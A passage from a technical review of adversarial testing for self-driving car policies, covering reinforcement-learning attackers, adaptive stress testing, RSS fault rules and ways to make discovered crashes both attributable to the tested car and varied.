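# Adversarial testing of self-driving policies: finding failures that are the car's fault and that differ in kind

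## What is tested, who attacks it, and what counts as a useful failure

Adversarial testing of self-driving policies is a method of finding faults in the software that drives an autonomous car. The driving policy is the part of that software that turns a description of the surrounding traffic into a command to the car. Testers let the policy under examination (the tested policy) drive one car (the tested car) in a simulator, train the other simulated road users (the attackers) to make it crash, and study the crashes. They keep the tested policy fixed throughout, so any crash is evidence about one version of the program.

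Policies differ a good deal in what they receive and control. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) tests learned policies that receive the positions and speeds of nearby cars and choose among five moves: speed up, slow down, change lane left, change lane right, or do nothing. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues) describes a public test platform for policies that set steering and throttle directly, with inputs ranging from a short list of numbers to camera images. Neither set-up includes the full software of a commercial robotaxi.

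Both simulators are closed-loop, meaning the tested car's commands change the traffic it meets next. At each step the policy and the other road users choose their actions, and the simulator moves everyone forward a little, then repeats from the new positions. In a plain playback of recorded traffic, by contrast, the recorded cars keep to their old paths even if the tested car brakes in front of them, so an attacker could never learn to exploit the tested car's reactions. In SafeBench, one module holds the virtual car and its sensors, another runs the driving algorithms, a third controls the other road users, the road layout and the traffic lights, and a fourth scores the result.

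### Why road miles are not enough

Fatal crashes are rare per mile, and that makes them hard to measure by driving. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how hard. Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a fatality. The probability of n clean miles in a row is then Rⁿ, and to rule out luck with confidence C a tester needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous car has no higher fatality rate than theirs takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the car's actual fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

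Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles needed to settle the question of deaths, but those miles must be free of fatalities and driven by one unchanging car. Waymo's total combines miles from successive software releases, and the company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

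The road data are now strong for more common crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

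Engineers can measure how often a large fleet crashes from its driving record, but they can't do this for the next release until it has driven. When a fleet rarely crashes, they also have few crashes to study. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about one every 1.5 million miles, and that includes crashes that other people caused.

An attacker in a simulator produces crashes far faster than road testing does, but its attack success rate, the share of simulation runs that end in the failure being counted, does not give the failure rate on real roads. If an attacker succeeds in half its runs, the tested car does not crash half the time in ordinary traffic, where it may never have met the situation the attacker created.

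### How an attacker learns

A tester can attack a driving policy by tampering with what it perceives, for instance by adding small errors to the positions it receives, or by leaving its perception alone and controlling how other road users behave. Only the second method is the subject here. Liu and colleagues prefer it because tampering can produce disturbances too noisy to occur in practice, whereas a car could merge or slow down on any road. This argument holds only to the extent that the simulator limits attackers to what real cars can do. Attacking through behaviour also leaves perception untested, so a policy that withstands every manoeuvre may still fail because a camera misses a pedestrian.

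Most attackers in this field learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An episode is one simulation run, from the starting positions to a crash or a time limit. At each step, the attacker receives an observation. In Liu and colleagues' system, this covers the five nearest vehicles, each described by a marker for whether it is present, two coordinates and two components of velocity. The attacker then takes an action, which is one of the five moves listed above, and receives a reward, a number that the researchers' program computes. The simplest reward is 1 when the tested car crashes and 0 otherwise.

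The attacker has its own policy, a neural network that assigns a probability to each action given the observation. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, the sum over the episode of each reward rₜ weighted by γᵗ. The factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

In policy-gradient training, the computer runs a batch of episodes and then makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and the others less so. A second network, the critic, estimates what to expect, and the difference between outcome and expectation is the action's advantage, A. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm of this kind, keeps each update small. If q is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

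min(q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" holds q within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, say, a successful action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%, so one lucky crash cannot overturn everything the attacker has learned. Multi-Agent PPO (MAPPO) extends the method to several attackers. In Liu and colleagues' version they share one network, which trains on the experience of all of them, and each then acts on its own observation.

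Nothing in this setup defines good or bad driving, so the attacker learns whatever behavior the reward favors.

### A reward for any crash

Suppose the tested car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and an attacker moves into its lane ahead at a steady 10 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s. If the tested car takes 0.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 5 m before it brakes. While it brakes at 7 m/s² to match the attacker's speed, the gap shrinks by another 10² / (2 × 7) ≈ 7.1 m. The tested car therefore needs an initial gap of about 12 m to avoid a collision.

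If the attacker cuts in 8 m ahead, even a perfect policy with the same reaction time and brakes would hit it, so the crash is not evidence that the tested policy brakes badly. If the attacker cuts in 20 m ahead and the tested car still hits it, something is wrong with the policy. The car would have avoided the crash even if it had waited almost 1.3 seconds before braking fully, or had reacted in 0.5 seconds and braked at a gentle 3.3 m/s².

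A reward of 1 for any collision gives both crashes the same score. Because the 8 m cut-in works against every policy, good or bad, it produces the reward more reliably, so training pushes the attacker towards crashes that carry no information about the policy. One of Liu and colleagues' main complaints about earlier attackers that sought direct collisions was that many of the crashes were neither caused by the tested policy nor avoidable by it.

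Writing a better reward helps only to a limited extent. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a reward that both restricted aggressive driving by the attackers and checked whether the tested policy was to blame. In its simulated highway example, 62.33% of the accidents were still ineffective after the first round of training.

Useless crashes also do harm if engineers train the car on them. A policy punished for 8 m cut-ins it could not have escaped can lower its penalties only by keeping away from other cars altogether or driving very slowly. Liu and colleagues warn that assigning blame wrongly can lead to an overly conservative driving strategy.

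An effective failure is one for which the tested policy is responsible, and a fault rule is the procedure that decides responsibility. The simplest fault rule for the cut-in would count a crash against the tested policy only if the gap was more than 12 m. This threshold depends on assumptions such as reaction time. If the tested car is allowed a full second to react, it needs 17 m, so a crash after a 15 m cut-in would no longer count as the policy's failure.

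### Why the same crash keeps coming back

An attacker that finds only effective failures can still be a poor tester, because it tends to find the same one repeatedly. Suppose that, from some starting position, it can cause a crash by slowing down in front of the tested car, which works in 90% of attempts, or by blocking its lane change, which works in 60%. If each crash earns a reward of 1, always slowing down earns an average of 0.9 per episode, while alternating between the two earns 0.75. The attacker therefore maximises its reward by dropping the second crash, because it gets no extra reward for having discovered it. Training makes this worse, since PPO learns from the attacker's current behaviour, and an attacker that blocks less often generates less experience from which to learn blocking.

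Liu and colleagues' training objective includes a small bonus for randomness in the attacker's actions, a common addition. The bonus keeps the attacker experimenting, but it rewards variety in single moves, and many different sequences of moves end in the same accident. Qiu and colleagues describe a general tendency for attackers to converge on the most probable failure. This convergence need not be complete, since different starting positions can call for different attacks. Liu and colleagues saw one trained attacker policy produce two distinct crashes for that reason.

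Diversity is how much the failures in a set differ from one another. Two hundred crashes after cut-ins between 18 and 22 m very probably come from the same defect. Qiu and colleagues measure diversity by counting accident types, named classes such as a rear-end collision or a collision during a left lane change. Other researchers compute distances between the cars' paths, group similar cases into clusters, or look at the spread of severity. Engineers and regulators can understand accident types, but a type describes how the cars collided and gives little information about why. A policy may hit the car ahead because it brakes late or because it was preparing a lane change, and both crashes are classified as rear-end collisions.

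### Three questions about fault

In this literature, "responsible" covers at least two questions: who broke the rules, and whether the tested car could have avoided the crash. Papers often mix in a third, whether the attacker's behaviour was plausible. The answer to one doesn't necessarily settle the others, as some variations on the cut-in show.

| What happens before the crash | Who broke a rule? | Could the tested car have avoided it? | Could a real driver do this? |
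|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker cuts in 8 m ahead | Attacker | Not by braking | Yes |
| Attacker cuts in 20 m ahead without signalling | Attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker holds its lane and speed; tested car moves into it | Tested car | Yes, by staying put | Yes |
| Attacker jumps a full lane sideways in 0.1 s, 20 m ahead | Attacker | Yes | No |

Fault is hard to assign when the attacker cuts in without signalling. A traffic court might blame the attacker, yet the tested car had 20 m and needed only 12 m to avoid the crash. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who are Waymo staff, say that automated cars should both start fewer crashes and avoid crashes that others start. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the people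 involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These are the company's own simulations, but they suggest that judging fault only by who broke a rule would discard many avoidable crashes.

Whether a collision was avoidable can depend on when the check starts. Suppose the speed limit in the example was 15 m/s. At the 8 m cut-in, the tested car was travelling at 20 m/s and could no longer brake in time. A car at the speed limit would have closed at only 5 m/s and needed a little over 4 m to avoid a collision. The collision therefore counts as unavoidable if the check starts at the cut-in, but as avoidable if it starts ten seconds earlier, when the tested car was already speeding.

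Xu and colleagues note that adversarial methods sometimes produce scenarios that violate traffic rules or physical laws. Scenarios that break traffic rules are still worth testing, because people break them every day and a car has to cope, but a vehicle that jumps sideways tests the policy against something it will never encounter. Other manoeuvres are possible and even legal but very unlikely, such as three cars closing in on a fourth in perfect coordination. A crash in that case can expose a real defect, though perhaps not one to repair first.

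In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) object to plain collision counts because these combine the car's own failures with encounters that no driver could have escaped and motion that no real vehicle could perform. They assign fault according to whether a reference driver, a standard model of a careful and competent human, could have avoided the crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses, is one way to determine who behaved improperly. Liu and colleagues rely on common-sense human judgment, and exclude both crashes that the tested policy did not cause and crashes that it could hardly have avoided. Their rule could either count or exclude the 20 m cut-in without a signal, but a rule based on avoidability alone counts it against the tested car.

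## Adaptive stress testing of a car at a crosswalk

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches a simulator for the most likely way a system can fail. The method began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes its use on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where the failure was a near mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

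AST penalises the attacker for unusual behaviour, which makes the crashes it finds more plausible but doesn't account for who is at fault. The crosswalk experiments soon produced plausible crashes from which engineers could learn nothing about the car.

### What the search controls

Koren and colleagues simulated a two-lane neighbourhood road with one car, one or two pedestrians and no other traffic. They tested a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that keeps a car in its lane at a safe distance behind whatever is ahead. It aimed for 25 miles per hour and treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle to follow, so it stopped for people in the road but ignored those on the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it.

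At each time step, the search picks six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A filter smooths these measurements before they reach the tested policy. AST therefore attacks the policy through both the pedestrians' behaviour and the car's perception. Once the search has chosen these numbers, nothing in the simulator is random, so the search can return to a promising moment by replaying the choices that led to it.

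Koren and colleagues compared two search algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried and mostly explores the branches that have scored well. The other is reinforcement learning with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can change the attacker. For a pedestrian who started 2 m from the centre of the car's lane, TRPO needed 800,000 simulator steps and tree search needed about 491 million. For a pedestrian who started 4 m away, TRPO again needed 800,000 steps, but tree search needed only 1.85 million.

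### A reward for likely crashes

The reward has three parts:

- 0 when the car hits a pedestrian;
- −10,000 − 1,000·D when time runs out without a crash, where D is the final distance between car and pedestrian;
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how unusual the search's choice was.

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the chosen action is from the expected one in units of normal variation. Here the expected action is that the pedestrian holds course and the sensors make no error. When the six numbers vary independently, M = √(Σ(aᵢ/σᵢ)²), where aᵢ is the chosen value of each number and σᵢ is its usual spread.

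*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains why this structure leads to the most likely crash. The large penalty makes any crash score higher than no crash, and the distance term draws the pedestrian towards the car early in training, before the search has found a crash. Among crashes, the one with the smallest total step penalty scores highest. If each step's reward is the logarithm of the action's probability, adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable crash has the highest total.

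M only approximates this, because the logarithm of the probability falls with M²/2 for a bell-shaped distribution. Four mild steps with M = 1 each are far more probable than one violent step with M = 4, since their M²/2 values total 2 and the violent step's is 8. But the crosswalk reward penalizes the four mild steps by 2.8 and the violent step by 1.6, so it wrongly ranks the violent step as more probable. The result also depends on the pedestrian model. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real pedestrians' movements depend on where the car is and how attentive the pedestrians are, unlike those in their model.

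Finding the most likely failure gives engineers something to repair and an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. It does not give the overall probability of failure, because a thousand other crashes, each half as likely, would together be far more probable. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

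Koren and colleagues tested three starting arrangements and found crashes in all of them. In two, they blamed the pedestrian, who had turned towards the car. In the third, the car hit a pedestrian who started 4 m from the lane centre and walked almost straight ahead. The car had ignored the pedestrian until they stepped off the kerb, so a possible repair was to extend its sensing beyond the edge of the road. This crash also required the least unusual behaviour, with a total penalty of 1.7, compared with 62 and 52 for the other two.

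The researchers traced the two useless results to their definition of failure, which included any collision. They proposed counting only collisions the car was responsible for, and noted that this would require a formal model of responsibility.

### The same unavoidable crash, 25 times

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) took up that proposal in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They objected that AST found crashes the car could not avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and that it kept finding the same kind of crash.

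The second test scene had two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the crosswalk. The lead car started 20 m from the crossing at 11.1 m/s, and the second started 17 m behind it at 12.5 m/s. Coming within 0.5 m counted as a failure, even without contact. With the plain AST reward, tree search returned the 25 failures requested, and a pedestrian caused all of them. Typically, the lead car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

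Much of this is due to the reward. A stopped car cannot get out of the way, and a pedestrian needs only modest accelerations to walk towards it, so the search can reach this failure easily and with little penalty. Once it has, the reward gives it no incentive to find a different failure.

Corso and colleagues changed the reward in two ways, one to address each complaint. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to decide when the car was at fault.

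### The RSS safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed RSS to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that engineers could check. RSS starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; do not insist on right of way; take care where visibility is limited; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

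The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose a rear car travels at v_r and a front car at v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes. RSS assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The rear driver takes a time ρ to react, may accelerate by up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

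or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the ground the rear car covers while its driver reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s behind one at 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and minimum and maximum braking of 4 and 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 14.1 = 51.3 m. With a reaction time of zero, which Corso and colleagues used, the first two terms vanish and the distance is 50 − 14.1 = 35.9 m.

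A gap shorter than d is dangerous, but the rear car is at fault only if it fails to respond properly. For a time ρ it may do anything except accelerate at more than a, and it must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car keeps to its assumed braking limit and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed with a computer theorem prover that the rule prevents lengthwise collisions.

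The proof holds for any values of the parameters, but the verdict on a particular driver does not. Suppose the rear car is 40 m behind and simply holds its speed:

| Reaction time | Rear car's minimum braking | Front car's maximum braking | Safe distance | Must the rear car brake at 40 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 51.3 m | Yes, after 0.5 s |
| 0 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 35.9 m | No |
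| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.8 m | No |
| 0 s | 6.9 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² | 12.8 m | No |

The last row uses the braking values from Corso and colleagues' experiment, 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity for both cars. A tester using the first row's settings starts to blame the car at a gap 27 m longer than a tester using the last row's settings does. Setting the reaction time to zero shortens the safe distance, so the duty to brake begins later, but it also removes the half-second grace period after that duty begins.

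Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what a driver may assume about other road users. If b_max is set extremely high, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already stopped, and in the example it would need a following distance of 65.4 m. Corso and colleagues chose zero reaction time because their simulated car had no built-in delay. They warn that industrial users should choose the parameters with care, since these affect which failures the search finds.

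### Sideways danger, and a rule left out

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. Corso and colleagues set the minimum sideways braking to 0.05 times gravity, about 0.49 m/s². With no reaction time, a pedestrian walking towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s then needs 1.4² / (2 × 0.49) = 2 m of clearance. Doubling the braking value would halve the clearance to 1 m.

Two road users are in danger only when both the lengthwise and the sideways distance between them are too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. If a pedestrian steps into the road well ahead and the car then closes in, the lengthwise distance became too short last, and the car must brake. If the pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the sideways distance became too short last, and a car that is not moving sideways has already responded properly.

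This works for the pedestrian who bumps into the car's door, but less well for crashes that somebody else starts and the tested car could prevent. In the earlier example, the attacker cuts in 20 m ahead at 10 m/s, and the tested car, traveling at 20 m/s, could have prevented the crash by braking. At Corso and colleagues' settings, the safe distance for those speeds is 21.9 m, so the lengthwise gap was already too short when the attacker began to move across. The attacker is therefore at fault, and the tested car counts as having responded properly even if it never brakes.

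Under the fifth RSS rule, when another road user responds improperly, a car that can escape by a legal manoeuvre must do so. Corso and colleagues used only the basic rules for lengthwise and sideways collision avoidance, so under their fault rule a car could be blameless even if it did nothing to prevent an avoidable crash. The original RSS also bases each road user's priority on location, which matters at a crosswalk. A pedestrian has priority over cars in a residential street, but is responsible for the collision if they step out against a red light too close for the car to stop.

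### Counting only improper driving

Corso and colleagues labelled every time step of a run as proper or improper for the car. Let τ be a run and f_imp(τ) the fraction of its steps that were improper. If E is the set of runs that end in a collision, the new set of failures is

E_RSS = {τ in E : f_imp(τ) > f_crit},

where f_crit is a threshold of at least 0 and less than 1. Only a run in E_RSS earns the reward of 0. A run that reaches the time limit outside the set receives −α − β·f_imp(τ), with α and β positive constants, and the penalty for unusual actions stays. The β term was meant to guide the search towards bad driving by the car, but with the minus sign that Corso and colleagues print, it lowers the reward as improper driving increases. The sign has to be reversed for the term to do what they intended.

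The threshold is awkward because the fraction depends on the run's length. If a car drives properly for ten seconds and improperly for one, f_imp is 9%. If the same run starts seven seconds later, f_imp is 25%. With f_crit at 20%, the same crash would count only in the shorter run. Corso and colleagues do not report the value they used. A high fraction also doesn't establish that the improper driving led to the crash.

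They tested this reward with a single pedestrian, using TRPO to train one attacker with the plain reward and another with the RSS reward. They drew 1,000 action sequences from each attacker and kept those that ended in a collision. In the most common type of crash with the plain reward, the car had done nothing improper. Every crash with the RSS reward included some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than 25% of the steps.

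That is a large change, but RSS was both the training target and the measure of success. The result therefore shows that the search can satisfy the rule, not that the rule picks out crashes an engineer would want. The two examples that Corso and colleagues describe are encouraging. The plain attacker walked a pedestrian into the side of a car that was slowing down, while the RSS attacker had a pedestrian step in front of a car that never stopped and drove improperly for the last quarter of the run.

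But sensor noise caused that second crash. Fault under RSS is based on the pedestrian's true position, while the tested policy had received a false one. The car as a whole was at fault, but the driving policy may have responded correctly to the information it had. If so, the sensors or the filter need fixing.

### A bonus for distance from earlier crashes

To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues paid the search for finding trajectories unlike those it had already found. They cut each path into n pieces and replace each piece by its average position, c. The distance between two paths is then

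D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n)·Σ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖,

the average gap between matching pieces. If two paths cut into three pieces lie 1, 2 and 3 m apart, their distance is 2 m. A failure now earns

(γ/μ)·Σ D(τ, τᵢ)

in place of 0. The sum runs over μ failures already found, up to the number the user has asked for, and γ sets how much variety is worth.

This measure of diversity is easy to compute and needs no list of accident types, but it has weaknesses. If two cars cover the same stretch at different constant speeds, the distance between them is zero, even though one collision may be far more severe. And because the bonus is an average, a near copy of an earlier failure can score well. With four earlier failures, a new path that coincides with one and lies 6 m from the other three scores 4.5, while a path 4 m from all four scores 4.

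In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, with the same number of search iterations, the bonus changed the 25 failures as follows:

| Who caused the failure | Plain reward | Distance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, approaching a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car, approaching a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Car, approaching another car | 0 | 6 |

In the four failures that the car caused, the lead car braked too little and came too close to someone in the crosswalk. In the six failures between cars, the second car followed the first too closely. The plain search had missed both problems.

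Fifteen of the 25 (60%) were still the pedestrian's fault. The distance bonus rewards a new kind of crash equally whether the car or the pedestrian causes it, so it didn't steer the search away from these crashes. The RSS reward might have, but Corso and colleagues tried it only in the simpler scene and left combining the two rewards to future work. Their experiments therefore produced one set of crashes selected for fault and another selected for variety, each from a single scene with a simple tested policy.

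### What later work did about fault and variety

Later AST work took up parts of this but did not combine the two remedies. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced single crashes with short logical descriptions of the behaviour that causes them, for example that another car signals a turn within a certain period and then speeds up. One description can generate many related failures, so an engineer sees a pattern instead of many separate trajectories. In an unprotected left turn, the descriptions produced at least ten times as many failures as a standard sampling method, and those failures were more likely to occur. Any collision still counted as a failure, both at the left turn and at a crosswalk.

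A related method, from *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022), also uses RSS in its reward. It tests an emergency braking system at a pedestrian crossing. At the start of each run, it chooses the starting positions, the pedestrian's speed and acceleration, and the weather. The reward rises with the number of time steps in which the pedestrian is closer than the RSS distance, so it measures danger but not whether the car responded properly. A car that brakes exactly as RSS requires can spend many steps inside that distance, so the reward does not separate the car's failures from the pedestrian's.

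Du and Driggs-Campbell, who had both worked on the 2019 paper, moved further from the original method in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023). They tested a car on a three-lane highway, where the search chose among five manoeuvres for each of the eight vehicles nearest to it. They dropped the likelihood term because there is no obvious way to assign probabilities to the manoeuvres of eight drivers who react to one another. Instead, they asked people to label moments from simulated runs as dangerous or not, trained a neural network on the labels, and rewarded the search for reaching moments the network classified as dangerous. Where the network was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead.

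They first tried to find dangerous moments by looking for times when the tested policy estimated that its best action was much better than its average one. This helped only slightly, because that gap is an unreliable sign of danger. A car boxed in by traffic at a comfortable distance has one good option and several terrible ones, so the gap is large even though nothing is wrong. The method also misses the moments just before an unavoidable crash, when all the car's options are equally bad.

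In one of the two starting arrangements, the median share of steps in which the tested car responded improperly was 32% with the human labels and 21% with a reward that used only the distance to the car ahead. RSS had no part in the training here, so this is better evidence than the 25% figure from 2019. (Xiao and colleagues, who assign fault with a reference driver, also keep RSS as a cross-check.) With the labels, the amount of dangerous driving also varied more between failures. But Du and Driggs-Campbell accepted every collision, and without the likelihood term, nothing in the reward discourages eight drivers from behaving in ways real drivers never would.

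Differential AST, another extension in Lee's work, is more directly relevant to fault, although he designed it to help engineers check a new version of a system against an old one. It searches for situations in which one system fails and a second does not. If the second system avoids the failure, we know the failure was avoidable without needing a formula for proper behaviour. Lee applied the method to aircraft.

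Other researchers have applied AST to new kinds of disturbance and new vehicles. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) uses it to find small weather effects on the tested car's sensors that make a vehicle driving straight ahead appear to be turning across the car's path. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates the probability of failure and finds the most likely failure in the process. AST itself is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships, and the objective is still to find the most likely failure, regardless of who is responsible for it.

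## Attackers limited to moderate driving: a lead car and groups of vehicles

Adaptive stress testing penalizes the attacker for unusual behaviour but still rewards it for crashes in which the tested car is blameless. Other researchers restrict what the attacker may do, reasoning that if the attacker drives moderately and the tested car still crashes, the tested policy must have made the mistake. This approach takes little work because nobody has to judge individual crashes or write formulas for proper driving. The reasoning holds well when one car follows another, but less well when several attackers surround the tested car.

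### A lead car with limits on its braking

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) put two cars in line on a straight highway, with the attacker in front and the tested policy, a neural network, driving the car behind. An earlier attacker by Behzadan and Munir had learned to hit the tested car from behind at high speed, which would make the attacker liable in a real collision. Unlike AST, Kuutti and colleagues' method does not alter the tested car's measurements.

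Every 40 milliseconds, the attacker chooses an acceleration between −6 and +2 m/s². It observes the tested car's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed between the cars, and the time gap h, which is the distance between them divided by the tested car's speed. An episode lasts five minutes or until a crash. The road's friction coefficient varies from 0.4 (slippery) to 1 between episodes, and neither driver can observe it.

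At each step the attacker receives

R = min(1/h, 100).

A time gap of 2 s gives a reward of 0.5, and a gap of 0.5 s gives 2. The reward reaches its cap of 100 at a gap of 0.01 s, which is 30 cm at 30 m/s. Without the cap, it would go to infinity as the cars touched. Because the reward rises steadily as the gap shrinks, the attacker gets feedback on its progress long before its first crash. The reward also favours causing a crash over having the tested car follow steadily. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Kuutti and colleagues used, having the car follow at 2 s for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, and a single step at the cap is worth twice that.

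Kuutti and colleagues tested two networks from earlier research. One had learned by imitation, which means copying examples of driving, and the other by reinforcement learning. Both were meant to stay 2 s behind the car ahead and had been trained behind lead cars travelling at 17 to 30 m/s. The researchers set four speed ranges for the attacker and did five training runs of 2,500 episodes for each combination of range and network. The total was 100,000 episodes, or more than 8,000 hours of simulated driving. The attackers caused 11,227 crashes with the imitation-learned network and 16 with the reinforcement-learned one.

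| Attacker's speed range | Crashes per run, imitation-learned policy | Average driving time before its first crash | Crashes per run, reinforcement-learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 47 hours | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 20 hours | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 86 hours | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 48 hours | 2.0 |

The imitation-learned policy crashed 2,433 times within the range of speeds it had trained for, so unfamiliar speeds cannot explain its failures. The other policy crashed 16 times, always when the attacker could reach 35 m/s, faster than any lead car in that policy's training.

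Both policies had earlier passed ten hours of hand-designed tests without a crash. Those tests included emergency manoeuvres, used the same acceleration limits and let the lead car go as fast as 40 m/s. They also made the wrong policy look safer. The smallest time gap was 1.74 s for the imitation-learned policy, which later crashed thousands of times, and 1.11 s for the reinforcement-learned one.

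Ten hours is a short test, though. The attackers needed 20 to 86 hours on average to cause their first crash with the weaker policy, so they would usually have found nothing in ten hours either. Their advantage is that they learn from the first crash. In the 12–30 m/s range, more than a third of the episodes after it also ended in a crash.

### The flaw behind the crashes

The imitation-learned policy speeds up whenever the time gap is more than 2 s, even if the car ahead is braking. Suppose it is driving at 25 m/s and the lead car is 75 m ahead at 15 m/s. The time gap is 3 s, so the policy accelerates, even though the distance is already shrinking by 10 m every second. The attacker learned to open a gap, wait until the tested car was accelerating hard towards it, and then brake as hard as its limit allowed.

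A simple calculation suggests that the tested car is responsible for these crashes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with the intended 2 s gap, which is 60 m, and the attacker brakes at 6 m/s² down to 12 m/s, the lowest speed in any of the tests. On the most slippery road, the tested car can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². If it reacts after half a second, it loses about 23 m of the 60 m before the speeds match. A follower that kept its distance would therefore avoid a crash even when the attacker brakes its hardest. In a single lane the follower can always keep its distance, because the car ahead has no way to take the space away.

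Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable by the time the attacker braked, but only because the tested policy had rushed towards a slower vehicle. A court might still give the attacker part of the blame, because it braked hard on an empty road at the worst moment for the car behind. The limits on speed and braking keep each of the attacker's actions within what real cars do, but the attacker can still combine those actions to cause a crash, which few drivers would try to do.

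### One style of attack per training run

Kuutti and colleagues noticed that each training run settled on one way of causing crashes, which differed between runs. In one run, the attacker repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the tested car was accelerating hard toward it, then braked. In another, it first slowed both cars to a low speed, then accelerated to its maximum, waited for the tested car to chase it, and braked.

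They recommend combining several runs to learn about more weaknesses. This is the simplest remedy for repetition and requires no change to the reward, but another run may not find anything new. Their two examples differ in style but amount to one finding, because both exploit the policy's habit of accelerating towards a braking car. Repairing that habit would probably stop both attacks.

In *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025) build repeated runs into the method by training attackers in a series. They combine RSS with dynamic time warping, which compares two paths by stretching or compressing their timing to find the best match. Unlike a fixed comparison of matching pieces, dynamic time warping can recognise two attacks as similar when one is only slower.

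### Several attackers and a penalty for aggression

Liu and colleagues point out that a reward based on the time gap works only for car-following. It captures little about a car in the next lane, and a single attacker cannot block a lane change and slow the traffic ahead at the same time. Their system, STARS, uses MAPPO to train up to three attackers with a reward that is not tied to any particular kind of accident.

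They call it the hazard arbitration reward. An attacker receives

- 10 when the tested car collides with an attacker or any other vehicle;
- −10.5 when the attacker changes lane, or accelerates or brakes beyond a set threshold.

A small extra reward based on distance speeds up training. Liu and colleagues do not report its size or the acceleration threshold.

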